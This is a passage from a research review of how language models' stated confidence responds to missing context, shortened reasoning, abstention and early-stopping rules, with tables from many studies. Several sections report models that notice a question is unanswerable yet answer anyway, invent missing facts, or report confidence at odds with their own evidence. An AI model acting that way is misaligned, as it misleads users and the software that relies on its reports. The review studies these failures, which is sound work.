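where $\bar{U}$ is the average uncertainty within a completed dataset and $B$ is the variance of the estimates between datasets. With more data missing, the completed datasets usually differ more, so $B$ grows.

*LLMs as Implicit Imputers* (van Buuren, 2026) applies this standard to language models. If part of a text is missing, each sampled answer can be seen as relying on a guess about that part, so the answers should vary more as more text is removed. The analogy provides a test of the model's behaviour, but it doesn't show that the model fills in missing text internally.

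### Four hundred shortened passages

The experiment used one question about each of 400 passages from SQuAD, a reading dataset whose answers appear word for word in the passage. GPT-4o-mini, a small chat model from 2024, received the whole passage, the first 50%, 30% or 10% of it, or no passage. It answered each question ten times at each level, in one to three words. Van Buuren used the share of the ten answers that matched the most common one as the model's confidence, and also calculated the entropy of the ten answers.

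For 148 questions, the answer clearly depended on the passage. A question qualified only if all ten samples agreed when the full passage was given, and in practice they also had to be right, so confidence and accuracy both started at about 1. Without the passage, accuracy fell to 0.05 but confidence fell only to 0.52, so the overconfidence gap grew from roughly zero to 47 points.

Three questions about Super Bowl 50, the 2016 final of American football's National Football League, illustrate what can happen when the passage is missing:

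| Case | Question | Correct answer | Answers without the passage | Questions of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised | Which team represented the AFC? | Denver Broncos | Denver Broncos | 54 |
| Biased | What does AFC stand for? | American Football Conference | Asian Football Confederation | 41 |
| Uncertain | What was the theme? | Golden anniversary | "Celebration of Champions", "Legacy Game" and others | 175 |

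The other 130 questions fit none of these descriptions. The spread of answers gives a warning in the uncertain case but not in the biased case. "Asian Football Confederation" is a reasonable reading of the abbreviation, and it is wrong only because the missing passage was about a different sport.

Memorised and biased answers can't be told apart without checking them. Together they account for the 95 questions on which the model gave the same answer every time without the passage, and it was right on 54 of them (57%). This count covers only questions that the model answered correctly every time with the full passage, but it shows that complete agreement can be weak evidence of a correct answer when the passage is missing.

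Van Buuren concludes that entropy responds to missing information and that confidence doesn't. Entropy predicted accuracy somewhat better than confidence did. With half the passage, it explained 24.3% of the variance in accuracy across questions, compared with 18.6% for confidence. But both figures are low, and both measures summarise the same ten answers. Entropy also isn't on the same scale as accuracy, so it can't be used to measure overconfidence until someone converts it into a probability.

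The paper also introduces a resolution ratio, the share of the original entropy that the available text removes:

$$\rho_R = \frac{\max(0,\; H_0 - H)}{H_0}$$

Here $H_0$ is the entropy without any of the passage and $H$ is the entropy with the text provided. For the question about the theme, $H_0$ was about 1.33 and the full passage reduced it to zero, so the ratio is 1. Across all 400 questions, the full passage removed about 81% of the entropy. When $H_0$ is zero, the paper sets the ratio to zero. A low ratio therefore doesn't mean that the text was useless, since the question about the abbreviation has a ratio of zero even though the passage changed a wrong answer into a right one.

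The 0.52 figure measures agreement among samples, not stated confidence, and it depends on how random the sampling is. Van Buuren used a temperature of 0.7, which favours the most likely answers and so tends to raise agreement.

The 148 questions included only those where removing the passage lowered accuracy by at least 60 points, which guaranteed a large drop. But the answers without the passage also had to vary, which excluded 41 biased questions. Including those would raise confidence to about 0.62 and lower accuracy to about 0.04, so the gap between the two on questions that depend on the passage may be larger than in the headline result.

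Confidence at intermediate levels of truncation is harder to interpret. The first half of a passage may contain the answer to one question and nothing useful for another, so the average confidence at 50% mixes cases where the model should be confident with cases where it shouldn't. A better experiment would record whether the remaining text still contained the answer to each question.

### Clinical questions without a correct option

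*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) measured five models' stated confidence on 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance examinations. The models gave an answer and a confidence, first with the original question and then with increasingly strong warnings. The strongest warning was that the information might be insufficient for a fully certain diagnosis.

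Confidence barely changed. GPT-5's average was 80.9% without a warning and 79.8% with the strongest one, and the largest drop in any model was about 4 points. The researchers hadn't removed any clinical facts, so the questions were as answerable as before, and accuracy stayed about the same (82.8% and 83.6% for GPT-5). They treat the steady confidence as a failure to respond to uncertainty, but it was the correct response to the evidence, even if confidence was too high to begin with.

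A second test changed the options. The researchers replaced the correct one with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer" and counted that as the right choice:

| Model | Accuracy, original options | Mean confidence, original options | Chose "insufficient information" | Mean confidence, correct option removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8% | 80.9% | 19.2% | 69.1% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 90.9% | 38.2% | 86.3% |
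| GPT-4o-mini | 70.6% | 90.1% | 36.8% | 87.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.0% | 90.8% | 15.6% | 97.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 49.8% | 98.7% | 23.8% | 99.8% |

GPT-5 abstained half as often as GPT-4o, but its confidence fell the most when there was no correct medical answer to choose. The two smallest models became slightly more confident. For software that accepts answers above a confidence threshold, a model's stated confidence can matter more than which option it chooses. GPT-5 gave a wrong answer with at least 80% confidence on 18.6% of the questions, compared with 42.8% for GPT-4o.

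Some of GPT-5's fall in confidence probably came from its abstentions. Its ECE in this test was 0.600 and its overconfidence gap was 0.499, so it must have been underconfident at some confidence levels. (A few other models' ECEs are smaller than their gaps, which is impossible, but only by about 0.01.) Since "insufficient information" was the only correct choice, GPT-5 must sometimes have chosen it while stating low confidence, perhaps because the figure referred to a medical answer instead. Its confidence in the wrong medical answers therefore probably fell by less than 12 points.

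The replacement option, "insufficient information", also doesn't describe the situation very well, because the question still contained everything a doctor would need and only the correct answer was missing from the list. A model that detected this might reasonably have selected "none of these" if it had been available, and otherwise the nearest answer. The abstention rates may therefore understate how often the models detected the problem, although the poorly worded option doesn't justify the confidence of Llama and Mistral.

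### When a guess is better than "unknown"

A question may still be answerable after its context is removed. *EconCausal* (Lee, Yun et al., 2025) asked models to predict the findings of published studies in economics and finance, for example whether a rise in the minimum wage reduced employment. Each question normally came with a description of the setting, such as the country, period and policy. One test removed this description and let GPT-4o choose "Unknown", which it did for only 6.8% of the economics questions and 9.4% of the finance questions.

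Lee and colleagues describe this as limited abstention. Whether it was a mistake depends on how much the description of the setting helps. Elsewhere in the paper, 19 models predicted 68.0% of findings correctly without the description and 73.6% with it. A model that replied "Unknown" to most of these questions wouldn't help much if someone wanted the most likely answer. A reliable model would answer and lower its confidence by about 6 points, but the researchers didn't measure GPT-4o's confidence without the description.

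Removing text can therefore justify a much larger change in confidence on one task than on another. In SQuAD, removing the passage made most of the 148 selected answers impossible to find, while in *EconCausal*, removing the setting eliminated a modest advantage.

### Reasoning about questions that have no answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some lack necessary context, such as "My dog was prescribed 5mg/kg Prednisone, how much should I give her?", which can't be answered without the dog's weight. The benchmark measures abstention recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model declines to give a definite answer, asks for more information or otherwise points out the problem. A language model judged the responses and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

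Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the chat models they came from. To see whether the amount of reasoning mattered, the researchers stopped one of them, s1.1, after 512 to 4,096 tokens of reasoning and forced an answer. More reasoning raised accuracy on answerable mathematics questions, but on unanswerable ones it left abstention unchanged in one dataset and reduced it in another. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B showed the same pattern, while OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results across its effort settings.

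Cutting the reasoning may therefore have opposite effects on reliability, depending on whether the question has an answer. But recall, the share of unanswerable questions that a model declines, isn't enough to show that a shorter trace makes the model better at recognising missing information. A model stopped after 512 tokens might decline more often just because it hasn't finished, and would then decline answerable questions more often too. An experiment needs to measure how often the model declines both kinds of question at every token budget.

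Models often express doubt in their reasoning traces but leave it out of their answers. Kirichenko and colleagues found more expressions of uncertainty in the reasoning than in the final responses, and in some cases the model invented the missing facts and continued. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models can detect that a question is unanswerable but answer it anyway.

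In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) examined when models notice that information is missing. They used school mathematics problems with one necessary number removed and questions from *AbstentionBench*. A prompt told the models that information might be missing and that, if it was, they should abstain and stop reasoning. The models usually noted the missing information within the first quarter of the reasoning trace but kept reasoning. Their traces were at least as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones.

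The researchers then trained four small models to stop sooner. For a trace of $n$ sentences in which sentence $k$ is the first to identify missing information, the reward was

$$r = 0.5 + 0.5\,\text{acc} - 0.5\,\frac{n-k}{n}$$

where $\text{acc}$ is 1 for a correct answer or a correct abstention and 0 otherwise. Abstention recall rose by about 15 to 18 points, depending on which of the paper's averages one uses, and accuracy on answerable questions fell by 3. The traces became 44% shorter.

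A control condition suggests that trace length isn't the main cause of poor abstention. Training that rewarded only correct answers and abstentions, not brevity, also improved abstention, although the average trace on unanswerable questions shortened only from 1,261 to 1,170 tokens. A simple length penalty cut that average to 243 tokens and also improved abstention, but it lowered accuracy on answerable questions by 9 points. Reasoning models seem to abstain poorly largely because their usual training does little to reward abstention, and a user can't fix that just by setting a lower reasoning budget.

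### Thinking on, off or reduced

The effect of reasoning also differs between models. *TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) tested 16 vision-language models on pairs of questions about simulated physics videos. In each pair, only one question could be answered from the video it came with. The other lacked the necessary evidence, for example because a wall hid the outcome or the clip ended before a tumbling die had settled. Some pairs used the same video for both questions, but one question asked about something missing from it, such as a ball of a colour that never appears.

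Several of the models had versions or settings with different amounts of reasoning. This table gives the share of unanswerable cases on which each one abstained, first with a standard prompt and then with an added instruction to reply "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient:

| Model | Reasoning | Standard prompt | Told to say "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | On | 49% | 78% |
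| | Off | 34% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Default | 30% | 83% |
| | Low budget | 30% | 86% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | Thinking version | 29% | 74% |
| | Instruct version | 38% | 66% |
| GPT-5 | High | 10% | 57% |
| | Medium | 9% | 57% |
| | Off | 12% | 66% |

None of these models declined more than 5.5% of the answerable questions, so a general tendency to abstain doesn't explain the differences. Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained much less with reasoning turned off, Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly changed with a smaller reasoning budget, and GPT-5 abstained slightly more without reasoning. Pramono and colleagues attribute the variation to how each model learned to reason, a plausible but untested explanation. The Qwen comparison also involves two separately trained models rather than one model with reasoning turned on and off.

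For Qwen, whether reasoning increased or decreased abstention depended on the prompt. The thinking version abstained less than the non-thinking version under the standard prompt, but more when the prompt allowed it to say "I don't know". The standard prompt described the model as part of a robot, stressed accuracy and efficiency, and didn't mention abstention.

The instruction had a larger effect than the reasoning setting in every row, which suggests the models often had grounds for doubt that they didn't express unless prompted. In Qwen3-VL-8B, simple classifiers trained on the internal activations could distinguish answerable from unanswerable cases. Classifiers trained on one kind of case and tested on another had AUROCs from 0.57 to 0.91. They worked about as well on cases where the model had given a definite answer to an unanswerable question. In the earlier evidence from text models,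 activations also contained information about correctness that the models' stated confidence left out.

Pramono and colleagues measured whether models abstained, not how confident they said they were. A model that answers every question might still report much lower confidence on the unanswerable ones, as GPT-5 did to some extent on the medical questions.

### Clues that arrive one at a time

Evidence can also be incomplete because a conversation has just begun. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, gave four open chat models a growing list of clues and asked for a guess and a confidence estimate after each clue. The answer was an object in one game and a city in another. After four clues, for instance, a model might have been told that the city was inland, tropical and in Southeast Asia. The answer was Bogor, in Indonesia, but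 many other cities would fit.

Across all stages, the models guessed right 13% to 34% of the time, depending on the model and the game. Their stated confidence was mostly between 70% and 90%. The average gap between mean confidence and accuracy at each stage was 61 percentage points. When the researchers asked the models to reason step by step before stating their confidence, the gap was 64 points, so extra reasoning did not make up for the missing clues.

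Stated confidence responded only weakly to new evidence. To separate the effect of a clue from that of a longer conversation, the researchers sometimes replaced the latest clue with an empty exchange, the question "Is this a valid hint?" and the answer "Yes". Averaged over the models and the two games, a real clue raised stated confidence by about 2.5 points and an empty exchange lowered it by about 1. The effect varied widely between models. In the city game, a real clue raised Llama-3.1-70B's confidence by 12.5 points but lowered Qwen2.5-7B's by 9.3.

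For some models, it worked better to ask whether the clues were sufficient to show that the guess was the only possible answer, and to use the probability of the token for "yes" as the confidence score. In the city game, this reduced Llama-3.1-70B's average gap between confidence and accuracy from 66 points to 5, and an empty clue lowered the score from 14% to 3%. In the object game, it barely helped Qwen2.5-72B, whose gap fell from 48 points to 46. The method also requires access to token probabilities. But it suggests that a model can sometimes judge whether it has enough evidence even when its ordinary confidence report doesn't reflect that judgement.

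More text can make confidence reports worse if it contains pressure instead of evidence. In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) let three small models answer a question and then tried to talk them out of the answer. ECE for stated confidence rose in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset, and the average rose from about 0.30 to 0.40. In the model they examined most closely, many more answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Falling accuracy therefore probably explains part of the increase, since the models didn't lower their confidence enough to match.

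### Summarised and shortened conversations

When a conversation grows too long for the model's context, products often drop its beginning or replace it with a summary. Zhang, Yang and colleagues tested a summary meant to keep every clue. Accuracy generally changed by no more than a point or two, as expected when no information is lost. Stated confidence changed much more, and in both directions. In the city game, Llama-3.1-8B's average fell from 87% to 73%, while Llama-3.1-70B's rose from 81% to 88%. The sufficiency score for Qwen2.5-7B in the object game fell from 63% to 13%. A confidence threshold chosen on full conversations could therefore accept a very different share of answers once the software starts summarising.

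Real summaries also lose information. *Beyond the Final Prompt* (2026) compared a model's answers when it had a whole conversation with its answers when it had less of it. The answers differed materially in 44.7% of cases when the model saw only the last message, and in 30.8% with a compressed version of the earlier conversation. Satisfaction ratings were almost the same for the compressed version as for the full one (3.78 against 3.80), so users would have had little sign that anything was missing. The paper reports no confidence figures for these answers, and no published study seems to have measured whether stated confidence falls when a summary omits something the answer depended on.

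## Using confidence to decide whether to answer and when to stop reasoning

Confidence reports most need to be reliable when software acts on them without anyone checking. In selective prediction, the software uses the report to decide whether to answer or abstain. Other systems use an early report to decide how long the model should reason, or whether it should look something up before answering.

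### When an answer is worth giving

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs $r$ points, and abstaining scores 0. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, giving it has an expected score of

$$p - (1-p)\,r = (1+r)\,p - r$$

This beats abstaining when it is above zero, that is, when

$$p > \frac{r}{1+r}$$

With no penalty, the model should always answer. With $r = 1$ it should answer when $p$ is above 0.5, and with $r = 20$ when $p$ is above 20/21 (about 0.952).

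The rule needs the actual probability of being right, so it works only if the confidence figures are calibrated. If answers given 96% confidence are right 85% of the time, each one loses 2.15 points on average at $r = 20$.

A developer can avoid this requirement by trying several thresholds on questions with known answers and keeping the one that scores best, because then only the order of the confidence scores matters. Dong, Qin and Shah (2026) confirmed this in *Know Before You Fetch* for a system that decides whether to retrieve documents. Recalibrating the system's confidence scores greatly reduced their calibration error but changed no decision in the 50 combinations they checked. However, a threshold chosen this way suits only the conditions in which the developer collected the answers.

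### Thirty competition problems and three penalties

Jurayj, Cheng and Van Durme (2025), in *Is That Your Final Answer?*, measured how the reasoning budget affects selective prediction. They gave the 30 problems of AIME 2024 to two 32-billion-parameter models, s1 and the DeepSeek-R1 distillation that Podolak and Verma also tested. They used budget forcing to set the length of the reasoning trace, from 500 to 8,000 tokens in steps of 100. They tried confidence thresholds of 0 (answering everything), 0.5 and 0.95, and scored the results with a penalty for each wrong answer of 0 ("Exam Odds"), 1 ("Jeopardy Odds") or 20 ("High-Stakes Odds").

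When the models answered every question, accuracy rose with the reasoning budget. At the higher confidence thresholds, accuracy on the answered questions sometimes fell as the budget grew. Only a few easy problems pass the threshold with a small budget, but harder ones also pass with a larger budget, and the models get more of those wrong. The drop therefore doesn't mean that the extra reasoning did harm.

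Suppose five answers pass at a small budget and all are right, while at a larger budget fifteen pass and thirteen are right. Accuracy on answered questions falls from 100% to 87%, because only 80% of the ten additional answers are right. If each right answer earns one point and each wrong answer loses one, the score rises from 5 to 11. If each wrong answer loses 20 points, the score falls from 5 to −27.

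With a penalty of 1, a confidence threshold of 0.95 gave much better scores than answering everything. The DeepSeek distillation and s1 improved about equally with more reasoning when they had to answer every question. With the threshold and a large reasoning budget, however, the DeepSeek distillation did substantially better than s1, whose confidence separated right from wrong answers less well. Jurayj and colleagues chose 0.95 as an illustration and don't suggest it is the best threshold.

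With only thirty problems, a single one can change the result at the highest penalty, because one wrong answer cancels twenty right ones.

This experiment measured confidence as the probability of the answer's tokens, not as a number the model stated. Stated numbers cluster at a few high values, so a small change in the threshold could admit or exclude many answers at once. The results therefore show how a budget and a threshold interact, but not how well stated confidence would work in place of token probability.

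### The same threshold at a smaller budget

A developer might choose a threshold with full reasoning and later cut the budget to save money. Here is an invented example with 100 questions:

| | Full budget | Reduced budget |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that pass the threshold | 60 | 55 |
| Right | 58 | 49 |
| Wrong | 2 | 6 |
| Accuracy on answered questions | 96.7% | 89.1% |
| Score with a penalty of 20 | 18 | −71 |
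| Score with a penalty of 1 | 56 | 43 |

With a penalty of 20, the score is 58 − 40 = 18 points with the full budget and 49 − 120 = −71 with the reduced budget. Abstaining on every question would have scored zero. The threshold is the same for both budgets, but answers that pass it are right 97% of the time with the full budget and 89% with the reduced budget, which is below the 95.2% needed to break even.

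The number of answers that pass falls only from 60 to 55, so someone who monitored only coverage would see little sign of a problem. With a penalty of 1, the reduced budget would still be worth using if it saved enough money.

Raising the threshold might make the score positive again, but only if most of the six errors still have lower reported confidence than the right answers. If the errors are spread evenly among the right answers, no threshold will make the score positive. A developer who changes the budget therefore has to test whether the old threshold still works.

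### Letting confidence end the reasoning

Software can also check confidence while the model is reasoning and stop it once confidence is high enough. Unlike the decision whether to answer, the decision to stop depends on how much further reasoning would help. A model that is 90% likely to be right should often continue if a few hundred more tokens would bring it to 99%, but it should stop at 60% if more reasoning won't help. By the formula above, each percentage point of accuracy on answered questions is worth $(1+r)/100$ points, which is 0.01 with no penalty and 0.21 with a penalty of 20. Stopping early is therefore riskiest when wrong answers carry a large penalty.

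A method by Kim, Lee and Kim (2026), in *Think Just Enough*, relies on stated confidence. It works as follows:

1. The prompt gives the model the ten confidence labels that Yoon and colleagues used, the highest being "Almost certain".
2. Whenever the model writes "Wait" or tries to end its reasoning, the software makes it state a label.
3. If the label is "Almost certain", the software closes the trace and the model answers.
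4. If the model tries to finish with a lower label, the software replaces the closing marker with "Wait" and the model continues for a while.

They tested three models on four mathematics benchmarks and GPQA-Diamond, the graduate-level science questions. The averages were:

| Model | Accuracy, full reasoning | Accuracy, early stopping | Tokens, full reasoning | Tokens, early stopping | Tokens saved |
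|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 76.8% | 79.2% | 9,260 | 7,512 | 19% |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.3% | 81.3% | 8,148 | 6,624 | 19% |
| R1-Distill-32B | 66.8% | 67.4% | 7,057 | 5,387 | 24% |

The small gains in accuracy could easily be noise, since two of the five benchmarks have only 30 problems each. But the method saved about a fifth of the tokens with no sign of lower accuracy. Overall, it did about as well as DEER, an earlier method that gets a trial answer from the unfinished trace and reads the probabilities of the answer's tokens, but it doesn't need access to those probabilities.

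However, the "Almost certain" label probably isn't a calibrated estimate. The models got 62% to 66% of the science questions right, so many answers with that label were wrong unless roughly 30% of answers never reached it. The method can still save tokens without losing accuracy if full reasoning would have got the same questions wrong. The model was also instructed to report high confidence only after thinking the problem through, so the label partly measures whether it has finished reasoning.

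When Kim and colleagues lowered the threshold to let QwQ stop at "Highly likely" on AIME 2024, it saved only 3% more tokens, and accuracy fell from 76.7% to 70.0%, a difference of two problems. Lowering the threshold another step changed little, because most reports were already in the top classes. Accuracy dropped much more noticeably when they used the method with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model.

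Stopping reasoning at a fixed confidence level also leaves less information for deciding whether to answer. If every trace that stopped early ended with "Almost certain", the label can't be used to tell which of their answers are right. A system that makes both decisions probably needs a second signal.

### Stopping when the answer has settled

A stopping rule can be based on predicting whether more reasoning would change the answer. In *Thought calibration*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained simple probes on the model's activations after each reasoning step. One probe predicted whether the model would answer correctly if stopped there. Another predicted whether its answer at that point would match its answer after full reasoning. A third predicted whether a step attempted an answer without adding anything new.

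They then used another 450 questions to set the stopping threshold. Their procedure, called Learn then Test, starts from the most cautious threshold and relaxes it step by step as long as a statistical test shows that the error rate is below a chosen limit.

On held-out questions from the same dataset, the probes cut reasoning tokens by up to 60% without losing accuracy. On AIME 2024, GPQA-Diamond and MATH-500, which the probes hadn't been trained on, they saved up to 20%. In the worst case, they did as well as cutting every trace at a fixed length.

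The probe for correctness was overconfident, which Wu and colleagues attribute to questions that the model could never solve. The probe for agreement with the final answer generally kept to its error limit, even on the new benchmarks. Agreement is easier to guarantee because it doesn't require a correct final answer. The agreement probe is therefore useful for saving tokens but unsuitable for the answering rule, which depends on whether the answer is right.

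In one example, a model had to find the last three digits of a large number. It reached the correct answer, 63, at step 38, when the probe gave a 72% chance that the answer was final. The model then went back to check its work, and the probe's estimate fell to 48%. At step 41 the model reached 63 again, and the estimate rose to 99%.

### The trouble with early reports

A rule that stops reasoning early has to rely on a confidence report made before the reasoning is finished, and such reports were often less reliable in the earlier experiments. If the model is confident in a wrong answer, stopping early also prevents the further reasoning that might have exposed the mistake.

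In *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026) took full traces from five reasoning models on five mathematics and science benchmarks and got a trial answer after every step. At the first step where the token probability of the trial answer exceeded 0.95, that answer was wrong 44% of the time on average, ranging from 28% on MATH-500 to 61% on AIME 2025. Waiting for three identical trial answers in a row was worse, with 64% wrong.

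For a penalty of 20, the answering rule requires a threshold of almost exactly 0.95. At 56% accuracy, a hundred answers given at that threshold would score 56 − (44 × 20) = −824.

With full reasoning, the model would have corrected 42% of these errors and still got the rest wrong. So roughly a fifth of the first exits would have replaced a right final answer with a wrong one, and about a quarter would have saved tokens on a question the model was going to miss.

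Checking repeatedly makes the problem worse because the software stops at the first high report, even if it is high by chance. Suppose a model hasn't yet solved a problem and each check has a 2% chance of producing a false "Almost certain". Over 20 independent checks, the chance of stopping too early is $1 - 0.98^{20}$, or 33%. Real checks on one trace aren't independent, so the actual risk is probably lower. But QwQ made about 55 reports per problem on AIME 2024 in Kim and colleagues' experiment, more than the 20 assumed here.

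A model that keeps reasoning can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. Nguyen and colleagues found that this happened with gpt-oss-20b less than 4% of the time on three mathematics benchmarks but 13% of the time on GPQA-Diamond. Still, stopping too early was the main cause of failure for most of the methods they tested.

### Safeguards

Min and colleagues' own method, PUMA, stops reasoning only after several conditions are met. A small trained model must first flag a reasoning step as repeating the previous one. The reasoning model's trial answer must then have a token probability above 0.98, and at the next flagged step the reasoning model must give the same answer with at most a slight drop in confidence. A fallback ends reasoning that keeps repeating itself.

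PUMA saved 26% of tokens on average across the five models, without lowering average accuracy. Removing its parts one at a time from a 7-billion-parameter model shows what each contributes:

| Version | Accuracy | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 58.0% | 0% |
| PUMA | 60.2% | 36% |
| Without the repetition check | 56.1% | 46% |
| Without the repeated answer | 57.3% | 38% |
| Without the confidence threshold | 53.7% | 55% |

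Removing the confidence threshold hurt performance the most. Confidence alone is a poor stopping rule, but it adds information the other checks don't provide.

Another safeguard is to track how confidence changes during reasoning. In *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics* (2026), correct traces from two 8-billion-parameter models reached high, stable confidence early, while incorrect traces ran longer and their confidence fluctuated. *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Temporal Reasoning Aggregation* (2026) combines confidence over several steps, so that one high reading isn't enough to stop reasoning.

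The method in *Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) lets the user choose an acceptable error rate, then uses questions with known answers to find a confidence threshold that satisfies it. It also stops the model if its confidence doesn't keep up with a second, lower threshold that rises as the trace grows. This avoids wasting tokens on questions the model is unlikely to solve. DEER and PUMA don't set their thresholds to satisfy a statistical limit on errors, according to a comparison in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026).

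The method's error rate is the share of all questions that get a wrong early answer, not the share of early answers that are wrong. With a limit of 5%, if reasoning stops early on 20 of 100 questions, five of those 20 answers could be wrong. Their accuracy would then be 75%, which is far too low for a penalty of 20. The limit also applies only to questions like those used to set the threshold.

Lee, Han and Kim (2026), in *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes*, tested what happens when that condition fails. Thresholds set for Qwen3-8B on AIME problems did substantially worse with other models and datasets. Their alternative needs no labelled questions. It resembles a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and repeatedly bets that the model's confidence signal will be above its recent trend:

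$$E_t = \prod_{i=1}^{t}\left(1 + \lambda_i \phi_i\right), \qquad P\!\left(\sup_t E_t \ge \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\right) \le \alpha$$

Here $\phi_i$ is how far the signal is above its trend at check $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is the size of the bet, fixed before that check. If the signal has no real upward drift, the gambler can't expect to profit, and the chance that the money ever reaches $1/\alpha$ times its starting amount is at most $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the software stops the reasoning once the money has grown twentyfold. The limit covers all checks together, so checking repeatedly doesn't push the chance of a false alarm above $\alpha$.

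But the guarantee covers only the signal, not whether the answer is correct, so a model that grows steadily more confident in a mistake still satisfies the rule. Saving tokens also lowered accuracy. Across three models and four mathematics datasets, accuracy was 56.7% with half the tokens, compared with 54.5% for the best version of *Conformal Thinking* and 72.6% for full reasoning.

### An independent comparison

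Nguyen and colleagues ran ten stopping methods on the same stored traces, so that differences in the reasoning itself couldn't affect the comparison. This table gives average accuracy on five mathematics and science benchmarks for some of the methods:

| Method | Gemma 4 E4B | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | R1-Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 60.4% | 82.4% | 80.2% | 82.1% | 76.6% |
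| No reasoning | 29.7% | 38.1% | 46.9% | 51.3% | 26.9% |
| DEER | 57.3% | 77.3% | 68.6% | 74.0% | 72.7% |
| PUMA | 56.3% | 79.9% | 65.1% | 78.4% | 73.8% |
| Confidence dynamics | 57.1% | 60.1% | 53.2% | 59.0% | 50.8% |
| Asking whether the reasoning is sufficient | 58.6% | 70.4% | 52.9% | 53.9% | 52.3% |
| Thought calibration | 49.3% | 66.1% | 30.8% | 51.9% | 55.3% |

Every method in the table lowered every model's accuracy. PUMA lowered it by about 3 to 15 points, although it had caused no loss on average in its developers' own tests. With thought calibration, Qwen3.5-4B was less accurate than with no reasoning.

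Part of the decline may come from how Nguyen and colleagues adapted the methods. They retrained the Thought calibration probes on different mathematics problems and reused PUMA's repetition detector unchanged on models it hadn't been tested with. This fairly tests whether the methods can be applied to a new model with little work, but it may understate how well they could perform with careful tuning.

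The comparison didn't include *Think Just Enough*. The most similar method it tested asks the model whether its reasoning so far is sufficient, and this did badly in four of the five models. Those models had between 4 and 20 billion parameters, while Kim and colleagues used 32-billion-parameter models, so size could explain some of the difference. Their success with stated confidence needs to be repeated on other models before anyone relies on it.

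### Deciding whether to look something up

A retrieval system can act on confidence even earlier, before the model has reasoned or seen any documents. Dong and colleagues had Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B answer factual questions from memory with thinking turned off. The confidence score was the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, and a threshold determined whether the model would read no passages, one or five before answering again. Podolak and Verma found that stated confidence was weak without reasoning, but this score comes from token probabilities and is used for an easier task, which is only to identify the questions on which a passage would help.

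Across seven combinations of dataset, model and document source, the researchers compared this system with the best policy that ignored confidence and had the same limit on the average number of passages. Such a policy might give one passage to every question or to a random half of the questions.

With a limit of half a passage per question, using confidence raised accuracy in all seven cases, by 1.0 to 7.5 percentage points. With a limit of one or more passages, it helped substantially only in some of the cases where the passages came from a large Wikipedia index. The largest gain at these higher limits was 5.1 points, for Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA.

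This is because retrieval can also do harm. On those TriviaQA questions, adding five Wikipedia passages changed 14.7% of the answers from wrong to right and 13.2% from right to wrong. Choosing perfectly between no passages and five for each question would therefore beat always retrieving, the better fixed policy, by 13.2 points. When the passages came from small collections that usually contained the answer, they changed only 3.7% of the answers from right to wrong, so there was little to gain from skipping retrieval.

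Confidence was much less useful for deciding how many passages to read. Among questions where one passage changed whether the answer was right, low confidence distinguished answers the passage corrected from answers it made wrong with an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.74. For going from one passage to five, the AUROC was 0.44 to 0.58, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

Getting the confidence score also takes time, because the model has to answer every question from memory first. For Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA with Wikipedia, this took an estimated 107 milliseconds, compared with 132 for retrieving one passage and answering from it. A system choosing between no passages and one would therefore have to skip retrieval on at least 81% of questions to take no longer than always retrieving one. When Dong and colleagues compared policies that took equal time, using confidence still raised accuracy in three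 of the four Wikipedia settings, by up to 4.4 points, and lowered it in every other setting.

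## How to test confidence reports under reduced reasoning

Developers who set a confidence threshold with full reasoning and later reduce the reasoning budget need to know whether answers given 90% confidence are still correct as often as before. Existing experiments answer this only partly. Some shortened the reasoning on questions where that barely affected accuracy, others removed text without changing the reasoning budget, and in most experiments the answer changed along with the confidence. The experiment proposed below combines parts of these studies to avoid these problems. Its cut-offs, such as a 5-point change in the overconfidence gap, are judgements that another group could reasonably make differently.

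### Budgets, documents and questions

The researchers ask one model the same questions with reasoning budgets of 0, 256, 1,024 and 4,096 tokens, and with no limit. Each question concerns a document of several pages, which comes in four versions:

- the complete document
- a shortened version that keeps the passage needed for the answer
- a version of the same length that omits that passage
- no document at all

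Comparing the two shortened versions separates the effect of losing evidence from the effect of having less text. Asking the questions without a document shows which answers the model has memorised. The design pairs every version with every token budget, because a model might detect a missing passage only if it has enough tokens to check for one.

Each document comes with two questions, one that needs several steps, such as working out how a company's profit margin changed from figures on different pages, and one that asks for a single stated fact, such as who audited the accounts. Reasoning should raise accuracy a lot on the first kind and very little on the second, and a pilot on other documents can check this. The model also has to get a fair number of each kind wrong, since AUROC can't be calculated without errors. The researchers shouldn't keep only the individual questions whose answers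 changed in a pilot, as that would exaggerate the effect.

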